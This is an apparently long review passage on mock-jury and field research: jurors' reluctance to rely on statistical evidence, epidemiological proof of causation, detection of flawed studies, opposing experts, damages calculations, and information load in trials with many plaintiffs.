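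Participants who could more easily imagine another culprit were less likely to find the company liable, with a correlation of about 0.35 across the four experiments in the dissertation. But they rated how easily they could imagine one after giving their verdicts, so some may have been justifying those verdicts. Niedermeier considers this unlikely, partly because people who wanted to justify a verdict would more naturally have adjusted their probability estimates.

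In the cab experiment, participants put the probability that a blue cab was responsible at 89% on average, but only 30% of them found the company liable.

### Later experiments

Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) replicated the Wells effect in the first of five experiments in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*. In the fourth, participants given a base rate and participants given a witness's reliability again made very similar probability estimates but reached very different verdicts. In the second, affirmative and negative evidence of equal strength had different effects on both estimates and verdicts.

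In the fifth experiment, Arkes and colleagues changed the strength of the evidence, and participants' estimates and verdicts changed with it. The change in estimates helped explain the change in verdicts, so participants were probably not just repeating a number. Jurors use the probability, along with other things, to reach a verdict.

In the third experiment, Arkes and colleagues added a witness whose testimony had no value as evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). This witness named either the same bus company as an informative witness had named or a different one. Participants rightly left their probability estimates alone, but the testimony significantly affected their verdicts, which is hard to defend.

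Tripp, a student of Arkes, tested whether the Wells effect arises because jurors misunderstand the civil standard. The participants, 152 psychology students, read that "preponderance of the evidence" means more than 50% and then took a one-question quiz on it. Tripp excluded the 38 students (a quarter) who got it wrong and another 22 who failed a memory test. Among the remaining 92, 44% of those who read the weigh-station version found the company liable, compared with 24% of those who read about tyre tracks. These figures combine versions in which the evidence pointed to Blue with a probability of 80% and versions in which the probability was only 40%. The Wells effect therefore appeared even among students who had answered the question about the standard correctly.

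In the 80% versions, the weigh-station group was more willing to make the company pay, even though it gave a lower probability that the company was responsible (69% compared with 77%). The lower probability is sensible, because the bus that the attendant logged may not have been the one that hit the dog.

### Unfairness and inference

Perhaps jurors think it unfair to hold a company liable because of a statistic. If courts relied on shares of traffic, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident in which nobody could identify the bus, including the one in five that grey buses caused. The Grey Bus Company would never pay for any of them and would have less reason to drive carefully. This unfairness may well explain some verdicts in the traffic version. It explains the tyre-track verdicts less well, because the tracks come from the accident itself and each company owns ten buses, so Blue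 would not be penalised for its size, yet jurors were still very reluctant to find it liable.

Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, think the reluctance extends beyond statistics to all circumstantial evidence, which requires jurors to infer what happened. In four experiments, participants preferred direct evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, even after the researchers controlled for the probability that participants assigned, whether the evidence was statistical, and how easily it ruled out other accounts. The researchers call this preference an anti-inference bias, and *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* describes seven further experiments on it. The bias cannot fully explain the Wells effect, because jurors are fairly willing to rely on the weigh-station log, which also requires an inference.

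Heller's *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (2006) applies the imagination theory to criminal trials. Jurors can usually imagine an innocent explanation for DNA or fingerprints more easily than for a confession or an eyewitness identification. If Heller is right, some jurors who acquit despite a DNA match have not underestimated its strength.

### Whether the reluctance is reasonable

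The philosopher Ross observes that many philosophers react to such cases as Wells's participants did. Several have tried to show that the reaction is justified. According to an article on Oxford University Press's blog, if a witness wrongly says that the bus was blue, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or bad light. But if someone wrongly believes that the bus was blue because 90% of the local buses are, there is nothing to explain, since that person took a gamble and lost. Some philosophers add that a statistic cannot give a juror knowledge of who was responsible, however high the probability.

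Critics reply that the victim and the company need a correct verdict, however philosophers define knowledge. *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings* accepts that a theory of knowledge might explain why people treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but denies that it could justify the law in doing so. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a prisoner who is 96% likely to be guilty according to statistics. Convicting him carries an obvious 4% risk of error. Convicting someone on an eyewitness's word also carries a risk, and the main difference is that nobody can calculate it as precisely. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further, arguing that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction as well as a civil judgment.

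This reluctance would lead to more wrong verdicts. In 100 accidents like the one in the Blue Bus case, juries would be wrong about 20 times if they always found the company liable and about 80 times if they never did. The philosophers are right that the two kinds of evidence differ, but they do not explain why that difference justifies about 60 more wrong verdicts. The argument from fairness and incentives is stronger, at least where the same company would have to pay every time.

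### Scoring jurors against Bayes' rule

The Wells effect looks much more like a view about what proof requires than a failure to understand the evidence. Participants' probability estimates are roughly right, and judges and philosophers who understand the numbers are also reluctant to base a verdict on statistics alone. Careful thought does not seem to remove the effect. Niedermeier warned half of the 60 students that they would have to defend their verdicts in front of the group, and in the complete-match version 14% of the warned students found the company liable, compared with 13% of the others. But jurors don't apply the view consistently, since a worthless witness affects their verdicts.

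Jurors can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable something is, but not to decide how probable it must be for a verdict or whether probability is enough. In the tyre-track version, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, since 80% of the blue buses match and 20% of the grey ones do. A juror who starts at even odds and ends at 80% has an effective likelihood ratio that matches this exactly. A researcher who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that more than 80% of these jurors had undervalued the evidence.

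In criminal trials, jurors can believe that a defendant is probably guilty and still be correct to acquit, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* describes four mock juries that considered a case involving human skeletal remains. Two of them acquitted, including one whose three named jurors all believed that the defendant was guilty. A juror on the other jury that acquitted said that "she probably did do it" but that there was not enough information to convict her.

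The Wells effect therefore cannot explain the experiments in which people's probability estimates rose too little after a DNA match, because in Wells's cases the estimates were about right. But it does make conviction rates harder to interpret. Mock jurors who acquit a defendant whom the police found through a DNA database may have undervalued the match, or they may have judged it correctly and wanted other evidence before convicting. Researchers need to ask for both a probability and a verdict to distinguish these explanations.

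## Experiments on epidemiology, research quality and damages models

The Blue Bus problem comes up in real courts when someone sues over an illness that a drug or chemical may have caused. Doctors usually can't tell from a tumour what produced it, so the plaintiff relies heavily on epidemiology, the study of how often diseases occur in different groups of people. The jury then has to use statistics about populations to decide what caused one person's illness. *Expert Testimony*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls proof of causation in these "toxic tort" cases a "particularly troublesome" area for the courts.

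### From a population to one plaintiff

The relative risk (RR) is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who were not exposed. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people develop a certain cancer each year, but 15 in every 100,000 users of a weedkiller do. The relative risk is 1.5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, 10 of the 15 cases among users would have happened anyway, and the weedkiller caused the other five. A user who has the cancer, and about whom nothing else is known, therefore has a 5 in 15 (33%) chance of having got it from the weedkiller. In general:

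probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Probability that the exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

A relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not, the civil standard of proof. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, discusses a ruling that let an expert rely on studies with relative risks above 2 to conclude that Actos, a diabetes drug, had probably caused a patient's bladder cancer.

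Under a strict threshold, all plaintiffs would lose if the relative risk were 1.5, even though the product harmed a third of them, and all would win if it were 3, even though a third would have fallen ill anyway. A relative risk of 5 implies an 80% probability of causation, the same probability as in the Blue Bus case, so the Wells effect suggests that many jurors would still hesitate to find for the plaintiff without other evidence.

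The formula also depends on assumptions that often fail, one of which is that the exposure is the only relevant difference between the groups. Suppose the weedkiller is harmless, but half of its users and a tenth of non-users handle another chemical that triples the risk of cancer. Because of this other chemical, called a confounder, users will have 1.67 times the cancer rate of non-users, and the formula will put the probability that the weedkiller caused a user's cancer at 40%, when the true figure is zero.

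Even without confounding, the relative risk is only an estimate. If a study reports a relative risk of 3 with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5, the probability of causation could be from 17% to 87%. The plaintiff may also have had a much larger or smaller dose than the average person in the study.

Some diseases have several causes that work together. In the Actos case, the expert blamed smoking as well as the drug. If two exposures each triple the risk and together multiply it by nine, each is 67% likely to have contributed to the illness of someone exposed to both. The two figures add up to more than 100% because many of these cases would not have occurred without both exposures.

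Finally, the formula counts only extra cases. If a chemical causes cancer at age 60 in people who would otherwise have got it at 70, a study that counts cases over whole lifetimes could find a relative risk of 1. The formula would then put the probability of causation at zero, even though the chemical brought every case forward by ten years.

### What jurors hear

In the Roundup trials, jurors hear experts disagree about whether the weedkiller can cause non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and whether it caused the plaintiff's. One jury found it more likely than not that Roundup had caused the cancer of a plaintiff named Hardeman. Hans quotes the trial judge, who wrote afterwards that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes the disease at all.

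The verdict and the judge's remark can both be right, because a civil jury needs a probability of only just over 50%. But jurors who doubt that a chemical causes a disease should account for that doubt when deciding whether it caused the plaintiff's illness. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the chemical causes the disease and that, if it does, the relative risk is 3. A relative risk of 3 implies a 67% chance that the chemical caused this plaintiff's illness. The overall probability is then 70% of 67%, or 47%, so the plaintiff should lose even though each step is more likely than not.

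The judge also called Monsanto's approach to safety "reprehensible", and jurors' opinion of a company could affect their view of the science. Hans describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people blamed a speeding driver more for an accident when he was rushing to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present, although the accident was identical. In Hardeman's trial, the judge reduced this risk by having the jury decide causation before it heard about the company's conduct.

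In the lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, families claimed that it had caused birth defects, and the two sides relied on different kinds of research. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the human studies. Animal experiments can show that a chemical is capable of causing harm, but they often involve much higher doses and cannot provide a relative risk for people.

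Plaintiffs can also use case histories, in which a doctor describes patients who took a drug and then became ill. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper, 1992) cites several experiments in which concrete cases were somewhat more persuasive than statistics. This could mislead jurors because a case history has no comparison group. Twenty patients with the same illness are evidence against a drug only if fewer cases would have been expected without it.

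Jurors may rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the science. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a filmed trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex the testimony was and how impressive the expert's credentials were. Jurors found the better-qualified expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on its content.

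Someone who cannot judge the argument can reasonably defer to the better-qualified expert, but well-qualified scientists can still present weak studies. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) also report that people are more likely to say they understand a scientific claim, even an invented one, if they hear that an expert understands it. In a mock court hearing with 396 participants, this effect made the expert seem more credible and gave the testimony more weight.

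### Whether jurors notice a flawed study

The *Daubert* ruling made judges responsible for checking scientific evidence before the jury hears it. They may consider whether a theory is testable, what its error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. But in a survey of state judges, only 5% clearly understood what makes a theory testable, and only 4% sufficiently understood error rates.

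The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes a 2000 study in which Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff had judges read about testimony that a social psychologist planned to give in a workplace case. Of the judges who read about a sound study, 17% would have admitted the testimony. The figure was 11% when the study had no control group, 17% when it had a confound, and 24% when the research assistant knew what result to expect. The study's quality made no reliable difference to the judges' decisions, so jurors cannot assume that a judge has removed bad research.

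Jurors do somewhat better, but only with the simplest flaw. In a simulated lawsuit over a hostile work environment, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) found that mock jurors rated the expert's study as better and the expert as more trustworthy when the study had been published, though their verdicts did not differ. McAuliff and Kovera did not find the same effect on ratings in a 2008 experiment, where only jurors who enjoy effortful thinking gave a study more credit for having a control group.

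McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested three flaws in the same kind of lawsuit. The expert described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and a woman who did not know which they had seen then interviewed them. The flawed versions differed as follows:

| Flaw | What the researchers changed |
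|---|---|
| No control group | All the men saw sexualised advertisements |
| Confound | One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements, and another interviewed the rest |
| Experimenter bias | The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen |

Mock jurors rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two. Their verdicts did not differ for any of the flaws.

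A later experiment repeated the test with 223 Californians and a child sexual abuse case. A defence expert described research in which 10-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered neutral or suggestive questions about it. In the version with a confound, the neutral questions covered only the main events, while the suggestive ones covered only minor details such as the look of the room. If the children asked suggestive questions made more mistakes, the cause might be the wording or the fact that children remember minor details less well.

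Again, participants marked down only the study without a control group. Most had noticed the other flaws, since 86% of those who read about the confound and 90% of those who read about the biased assistant correctly reported these facts afterwards. But they didn't treat them as reasons to doubt the results. Jurors may therefore need someone to point out a flaw and explain why it matters.

Jurors may still give these two flaws some weight despite this result. Ratings of the two studies also did not differ reliably from those of the study without a control group, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. The experts in all these experiments described psychological research, and jurors might find it easier to see that farmworkers who use one pesticide probably use others too.

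Even when people notice a study's quality, it may make little difference to their verdict. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave laypeople and people with doctorates several short criminal cases. In each, a defence lawyer cited memory research that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. They varied whether the cited study had about 10 participants or about 1,000. In one experiment they also varied whether its authors had registered their plan in advance. In another they also varied whether it was a first study, a replication or a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results).

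| Average confidence in the research (out of 100) | About 10 participants | About 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, first experiment | 53 | 68 |
| Laypeople, second experiment | 54 | 65 |
| Doctorate holders, first experiment | 43 | 70 |
| Doctorate holders, second experiment | 50 | 73 |

Laypeople trusted research more when the study was large, but only doctorate holders trusted it more when it had been replicated or came from a meta-analysis. Registering a study in advance made no clear difference to either group's trust. None of these features changed how guilty people thought the suspects were, and those who trusted the research more did not rate the suspects as less guilty.

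It is hard to know how much the research should have affected participants' ratings of guilt. They may already have believed, for example, that suggestive questions can mislead a teenage witness, in which case they would have learned little from a study of 1,000 people. Wiechert and colleagues also had no group that read the cases without any research, so the experiment cannot show whether the research affected the ratings.

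### Opposing experts

The obvious way to explain a flaw to jurors is to call another expert. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a written trial in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some mock jurors read no opposing testimony, some read standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read testimony in which that expert discussed the methods of the defence's research.

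The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whereas an effective one should do more damage to a flawed study than to a sound one. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called this expert, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the expert discussed its methods. They rated the sound study above one without a control group only if the opposing expert had discussed methods. This was the one sign of better judgement, and the difference was only marginally significant.

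A plaintiff in a toxic tort case has the burden of proof, so jurors who come to doubt every expert should find for the defendant, even if the plaintiff's studies are sound. The defendant could therefore benefit from calling an opposing expert without persuading jurors that its own science is better.

Later experiments on forensic evidence appear more encouraging. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave 1,716 adults a robbery case in which a fingerprint examiner testified for the prosecution. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the forensic-statistics centre that funded the research, gives the share who voted to convict:

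| Fingerprint evidence | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Defence expert finds the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defence expert finds that the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

These participants did respond to what the opposing expert said. If they had simply become sceptical whenever two experts disagreed, the three rebuttals would have had similar effects. The last two rows also make sense, because if jurors trust two experts equally and one finds a match while the other excludes the defendant, the fingerprint should count for little and the conviction rate should return to about 24%.

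It is less clear whether the general warning about error had the right effect. If examiners falsely match prints in only 1 comparison in 100, a match is still strong evidence. Jurors who had thought the method infallible should then be slightly less confident in the match, but most would still have reason to convict. If false matches are much more common, an 18-point fall in the conviction rate may be too small.

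Participants' views about wrongful verdicts also affected how they responded to the defence expert. When the expert said the print was too poor to compare, participants who thought wrongful acquittals worse than wrongful convictions put the probability of guilt at 69% on average, compared with about 55% for the others. The gap almost disappeared when the expert instead excluded the defendant as the source of the print.

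In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, 2024), most participants convicted when a firearms examiner testified unopposed. When the defence called an expert, participants convicted significantly less often and thought firearms examination less reliable in general. Cross-examination, which costs the defence much less than hiring an expert, made no difference to verdicts in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020). In another experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison. They acquitted more often when a defence expert explained its limits, but instructions from the judge had no effect.

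The fingerprint and hair experiments are consistent with Levett and Kovera's finding that an opposing expert can reduce the weight of testimony. To learn whether opposing experts help jurors tell good science from bad, researchers also have to vary the quality of the original testimony, as Levett and Kovera did. A defence expert who makes jurors doubt a careless fingerprint comparison may make them doubt a careful one just as much.

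### Damages models

Once a plaintiff has won, jurors may have to turn a loss into a sum of money. Suppose an injury costs someone $50,000 a year in wages for the next 20 years. The total is $1 million, but a plaintiff who received $1 million today could invest it and end up with more than the lost wages. An economist therefore works out what each future payment is worth now. At an interest rate of 3%, the $50,000 due in a year is worth $48,544 today, and the $50,000 due in 20 years is worth only $27,684. For equal payments at the end of each year, the sum is:

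value today = yearly loss × [1 − (1 + rate)^−years] ÷ rate

This gives about $744,000 at 3% and $623,000 at 5%, so two experts who agree on the injury, the job and the length of time can still differ by about $121,000. If the plaintiff's wages would have grown by 3% a year, that growth would cancel out a 3% interest rate, and the loss would be worth the full $1 million.

Few jurors make such calculations themselves. In 1990 Raitz and colleagues gave jurors in Colorado an age discrimination case in which the employer was already liable. Each juror read a version with no expert, with an economist for the plaintiff, or with an economist on each side. Awards were significantly higher when experts testified, and nearly half of the jurors chose exactly the amount the testimony suggested. Jurors rarely considered compound growth.

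The higher awards may be justified, since jurors without an expert may have underestimated years of lost pay. For a juror who cannot do the calculation, adopting an economist's figure may be better than guessing. But jurors who copy the total also accept the interest rate and any other assumptions behind it, even if they are wrong.

Diamond and Casper studied how jurors choose between two damages models. They showed 1,022 people on jury duty in Illinois a 75-minute film of a price-fixing trial. A road builder was suing two suppliers that had illegally agreed on a price for crushed rock. The plaintiff's expert put the road builder's losses at $490,000, and the defendants' expert put them at $35,000.

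One expert used a "yardstick" model, which compared the plaintiff with a similar company in a state without price-fixing. Jurors had to judge whether the two companies were really alike. The other expert used a statistical model, which predicted from earlier prices what the rock would have cost without the agreement. Its accuracy depended on whether it included everything that affects prices. The statistical expert testified for the plaintiff before half of the jurors and for the defendants before the other half.

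The average award was $217,000 when the plaintiff's expert used the statistical model and $201,000 when the plaintiff's expert used the yardstick, a difference that could be due to chance. Jurors thought the statistical expert was more knowledgeable but much less clear than the yardstick expert, and Diamond and Casper conclude that these impressions offset each other. Among jurors who found the two experts about equally clear, the average award was $221,000 when the statistical expert testified for the plaintiff and $168,000 when he testified for the defendants.

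Jurors who understood the statistical expert better also found him slightly more persuasive (the correlation was 0.12), so the statistics did not persuade jurors by confusing them. The experiment could not show whether jurors chose the better model, because the statistical expert supported $490,000 for one side and $35,000 for the other, and neither figure was the correct one.

Jurors also changed their awards according to what they thought would happen to the money. American law triples the damages in price-fixing cases to punish offenders and deter others, and courts usually keep this from the jury. Diamond and Casper varied what the judge said:

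| Judge's instruction | Average award before deliberation |
|---|---|
| The court will triple the award | $155,000 |
| The court will triple the award, but jurors should ignore this | $176,000 |
| The same, with an explanation of why the law triples awards | $214,000 |
| Nothing about tripling | $212,000 |
| The judge may add an amount for punishment | $259,000 |

Many jurors who knew about the tripling seem to have reduced their awards to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall. Telling them to ignore the tripling made no reliable difference, but explaining the reason for it brought their awards back to the level of those made by jurors who didn't know about it. Diamond and Casper had expected the last instruction to lower awards by leaving punishment to the judge. They think it raised awards because it made the offence seem more serious without telling jurors how much the judge would add.

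Some of the jurors then deliberated in groups of about six. The juries awarded $269,000 on average, 26% more than their members had favoured beforehand. Jurors who said they had taken a statistics course were three times as likely as the others to become foreperson. The final award also followed the foreperson's initial figure much more closely if the foreperson was one of these jurors (a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.08). Jurors may have been right to look for relevant knowledge, but 35% of them claimed to have taken a statistics course, and Diamond and Casper suspect that many were counting other mathematics classes.

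## Experiments and field data on information load

The jurors in Diamond and Casper's price-fixing case had one plaintiff and two damages experts to consider. Some trials are far larger, and in the 1980s American lawyers argued over whether certain civil cases are too complex for any jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, but Scott (1989) recounts in *An Application of the Elaboration Likelihood Model to Jurors' Decision Making* that some lawyers wanted an exception, because a jury that cannot follow the evidence may deny their clients a fair hearing.

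### What makes a trial complex

A trial may involve a lot of evidence, or many parties with separate claims. Witnesses may use technical language, experts may contradict each other, and the law may be hard to apply. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes the decisions in a lawsuit over a faulty product. Using different evidence for each question, jurors may have to decide whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, how much compensation is due, how much the plaintiff was to blame, and whether to punish the manufacturer.

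Vidmar, in *The Performance of the American Civil Jury*, calls the length of a trial a poor proxy for its complexity. Two weeks of testimony about deliveries may be tedious but easy to follow, while an hour on a statistical model may be too hard for anyone in the courtroom to understand.

Extra parties are a particular problem because they multiply the decisions jurors must make. When a court consolidates lawsuits, it tries several people's claims together, but the jury must still decide each plaintiff's claim against each defendant. With ten plaintiffs and four defendants, that means 40 decisions about liability, before any about damages. But according to Greene, 70% of the tort trials in large American counties in 2001 had a single plaintiff. Trials with several experts are more common. Federal judges who described their latest civil trial with expert witnesses reported an average of 3.0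 experts in 1991 and 4.1 in 1998.

### Adding plaintiffs to a mock trial

From the late 1980s, the psychologists Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens and their colleagues ran a series of simulated injury lawsuits to learn what happens as the information load (the amount jurors have to take in) increases. In these cases, several plaintiffs sue the same defendant, but some have much worse injuries than others, so jurors who distinguish between them should award them different amounts.

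Researchers cannot tell from the total award whether jurors based each plaintiff's award on that plaintiff's injuries. Suppose four plaintiffs have lost $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $1 million. A jury that gives each of them $400,000 gets the total right, but the least injured plaintiff receives four times their loss and the most injured receives 40% of theirs. Researchers have to compare awards with injuries for each plaintiff separately.

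Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed versions of a videotaped trial to adults eligible for jury service. The versions differed in information load, including the number of plaintiffs, and in the complexity of the witnesses' language. The mock jurors matched the awards to the injuries only when both the load was low and the language was simpler.

Horowitz and Bordens (2000), in *The consolidation of plaintiffs*, showed 135 adults a trial lasting five to six hours in which 1, 2, 4, 6 or 10 plaintiffs claimed to have repetitive stress injuries of differing severity. As the number of plaintiffs rose, mock jurors processed the evidence less well and were more likely to find the defendant liable. Awards were highest with four plaintiffs and then began to fall.

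The two experiments had conflicting results on liability, and in 1996 the mock jurors blamed the defendant less when there were more plaintiffs. The cases were different, and the later experiment had about 27 people for each number of plaintiffs, so neither result settles which way the effect usually goes. But both experiments found that jurors handled the evidence or the awards worse under a heavier load.

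It can be reasonable to find liability more readily when there are more plaintiffs, because ten workers with the same injury can be better evidence against a keyboard than one. But the number of plaintiffs at trial depends on how many the lawyers found and the judge allowed, and, as with case histories, it means little without a comparison group.

*The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking* (Horowitz and Bordens, 2002) reports a later experiment in which 567 people formed juries of six or twelve and watched a trial with either one or four plaintiffs. Juries' punitive awards were less predictable with four plaintiffs. Juries of six that took no notes gave multiple plaintiffs the most compensation. Juries of twelve recalled more of the relevant evidence and relied less on the irrelevant evidence, so some of the harm from a heavy information load may depend on jury size.

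### Technical language

In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) varied the information load, how technical the experts' language was, and whether the evidence clearly favoured the plaintiffs or was ambiguous. When the evidence clearly favoured the plaintiffs, technical language helped them by making the witnesses more credible. The experiment had only 120 mock jurors, or about 15 per combination if the researchers divided them evenly. A research grant listed on Grantome describes a plan to vary similar features with 864 people.

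University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) describes a much larger experiment by Olivia Bullock in which technical language also worked against the defendant. More than 1,000 people read expert testimony in a fraud case, written either with the usual jargon or in plainer words. Those who read the jargon found the testimony harder to process and voted guilty more often. Bullock's explanation is that people misattribute their discomfort to the defendant.

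Readers of the jargon version may have convicted more often partly because it sounded more incriminating. In *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* (Braccia, 2026), the plain version replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt transfers", which removed an accusation of fraud from a fraud trial along with a difficult word. A better test would use pairs of terms that ordinary readers rate as equally incriminating.

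### Why jurors stop telling plaintiffs apart

Limited memory is the most obvious cause. A juror who has heard ten medical histories may no longer remember which plaintiff had surgery and which had a sore wrist. But forgetting cannot explain everything. In a 1996 study, complex language prevented mock jurors from matching awards to injuries even though it did not affect their memory.

The 2001 experiment suggests that jurors have trouble selecting and organising what they remember. Many psychologists think that jurors build a story about what happened and why, then choose the verdict that fits it. When the evidence was ambiguous, the mock jurors recalled more facts and considered more alternative accounts, which suggests that they were trying hard. But their accounts were poorer and relied on evidence that proved less. In a trial with ten plaintiffs, jurors can construct one story about a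 careless company hurting its workers much more easily than ten stories with different endings, and that single story gives them little reason to award the workers different amounts.

Research outside the courtroom also suggests that people simplify when a task becomes harder. Scott describes an experiment by Payne in which people given more information stopped evaluating it thoroughly and consistently. Jurors have a stronger motive to be careful than most participants in such experiments, but that may not help if they cannot keep track of the evidence.

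One severely injured plaintiff can also distort how jurors judge the other plaintiffs' cases. Greene reports that mock jurors consider the severity of an injury when deciding whether the defendant is liable, although legally it should affect only the amount of compensation. If they do the same in a joint trial, the worst injury could make the defendant seem more at fault in every plaintiff's case.

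Plaintiffs with milder injuries can also affect the award to a severely injured one. The Jury Expert describes a 1988 experiment in which Horowitz and Bordens tried a severely injured plaintiff's claim together with claims from people with milder injuries. The severely injured plaintiff received less than in a separate trial, although the total award was larger. If jurors pull every award towards an average for the group, that would explain both why the most injured plaintiff received less and why the others might gain. Another theory, that people treat the most extreme member of a group as typical of it, would explain only the others' gain.

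### Real trials with many plaintiffs

Some real verdicts look like extreme cases of this averaging. In a lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson, a jury divided $4.7 billion equally among 22 women who blamed talcum powder for their cancer. The Daily BS's *Multiple plaintiffs breed jackpot verdicts, study shows* (2026) reports that some of the women had died, others were in remission, and their exposure to the powder differed. Bexis, who writes for a blog on defending drug and device companies, describes an eight-week trial in which 27 plaintiffs suing Du Pont received identical awards.

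The Daily BS took the talcum case from a study by Christopher Appel, a law-firm attorney who opposes consolidation. Appel found that plaintiffs won 36 of 42 trials with more than one plaintiff, compared with about half of civil trials overall. This comparison does not show that consolidation caused the difference, because lawyers and judges do not choose cases for joint trial at random, and the cases tried jointly may be stronger.

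*Explaining the Flood of Asbestos Litigation* (White, 2002) compared the outcomes of about 5,500 plaintiffs in asbestos trials between 1987 and 2002, adjusting for differences such as the plaintiff's disease, smoking and the state where the trial took place. Trying two or three claims together raised a plaintiff's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and trying four or five together raised it by 11. Larger groups had no clear advantage. In trials of eight or more plaintiffs, compensatory awards were $173,000 lower than in single-plaintiff trials. The pattern resembles that of the mock trials of 2000, where awards rose when a few plaintiffs were tried together and fell when there were more.

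White also found that in two-plaintiff trials, the correlation between the plaintiffs' compensatory damages was 0.76. When White paired plaintiffs from separate trials at random and allowed for differences between states, the correlation was 0.31. Jurors may have failed to distinguish between plaintiffs in the same trial, but those plaintiffs have often worked at the same place, so their cases may really have been more alike.

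The asbestos data give less support to the idea that one very sick plaintiff helps the rest. Plaintiffs whose trial included someone with a more serious type of disease were 6 percentage points less likely to win. White could not test whether a more disabled plaintiff with the same disease had a different effect.

American Legal Blogger's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Nixes Consolidated Trial* (2026) describes a ruling against trying four sexual abuse lawsuits together. The alleged events took place at different times and places over 16 years, and the court thought a joint trial would risk prejudice and confusion.

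### Complexity and agreement with the judge

If heavy loads impair jurors this much, one might expect juries in complex trials to reach verdicts that surprise the judge. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, tested this prediction in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. The 103 presiding judges rated the complexity of the evidence, the law and the lawyers' arguments. They also reported each trial's length and its number of witnesses, documents, parties and claims or charges.

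Heuer and Penrod analysed which of these measures rose and fell together and found three separate components: the complexity of the evidence, the amount of evidence, and the complexity of the law. Each component affected how jurors assessed the trial, but none was significantly related to whether the judge agreed with the jury's verdict.

This result counts against the claim that juries in complex cases reach verdicts that would baffle a judge. Vidmar describes an older study of federal trials in which judges and lawyers also thought juries had decided difficult cases correctly. *Juror comprehension and complexity* (2001) uses research on three very different jury systems to question the assumption that complexity generally reduces comprehension.

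But the field result is compatible with the mock trials, partly because the researchers measured different things. A judge and a jury can agree that a company is liable to all ten plaintiffs, and the jury can then award every plaintiff the same sum. They would agree completely on liability, even though the jury had failed in the way that Horowitz and colleagues observed.

Agreement is also an indirect measure of comprehension, since few judges have scientific training either. If judge and jury both rely on the same impressive witness, they will agree whether that witness is right or wrong. In this invented example, accuracy falls sharply while agreement hardly changes:

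| Type of trial | Judge and jury are each right | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: each decides independently | 90% | 82% |
| Complex, first half: each decides independently | 80% | 68% |
| Complex, second half: both follow the same expert | 60% | 100% |
| All complex trials | 70% | 84% |

The number of trials also limits what Heuer and Penrod could detect. Suppose judges and juries agree 78% of the time overall, as Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in the 1950s. If agreement were ten percentage points lower in the more complex half of 160 trials than in the other half, a simple comparison would miss the difference about two times in three. Heuer and Penrod's result therefore makes a large drop in agreement unlikely, but they could have missed a moderate one.

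Real juries may also cope better than people watching a compressed trial, because extra deliberation time could offset some of the extra load. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, report that juries in longer trials discussed the case for longer before voting, based on 50 civil trials in Arizona where researchers recorded the deliberations.

### Beyond the tested range

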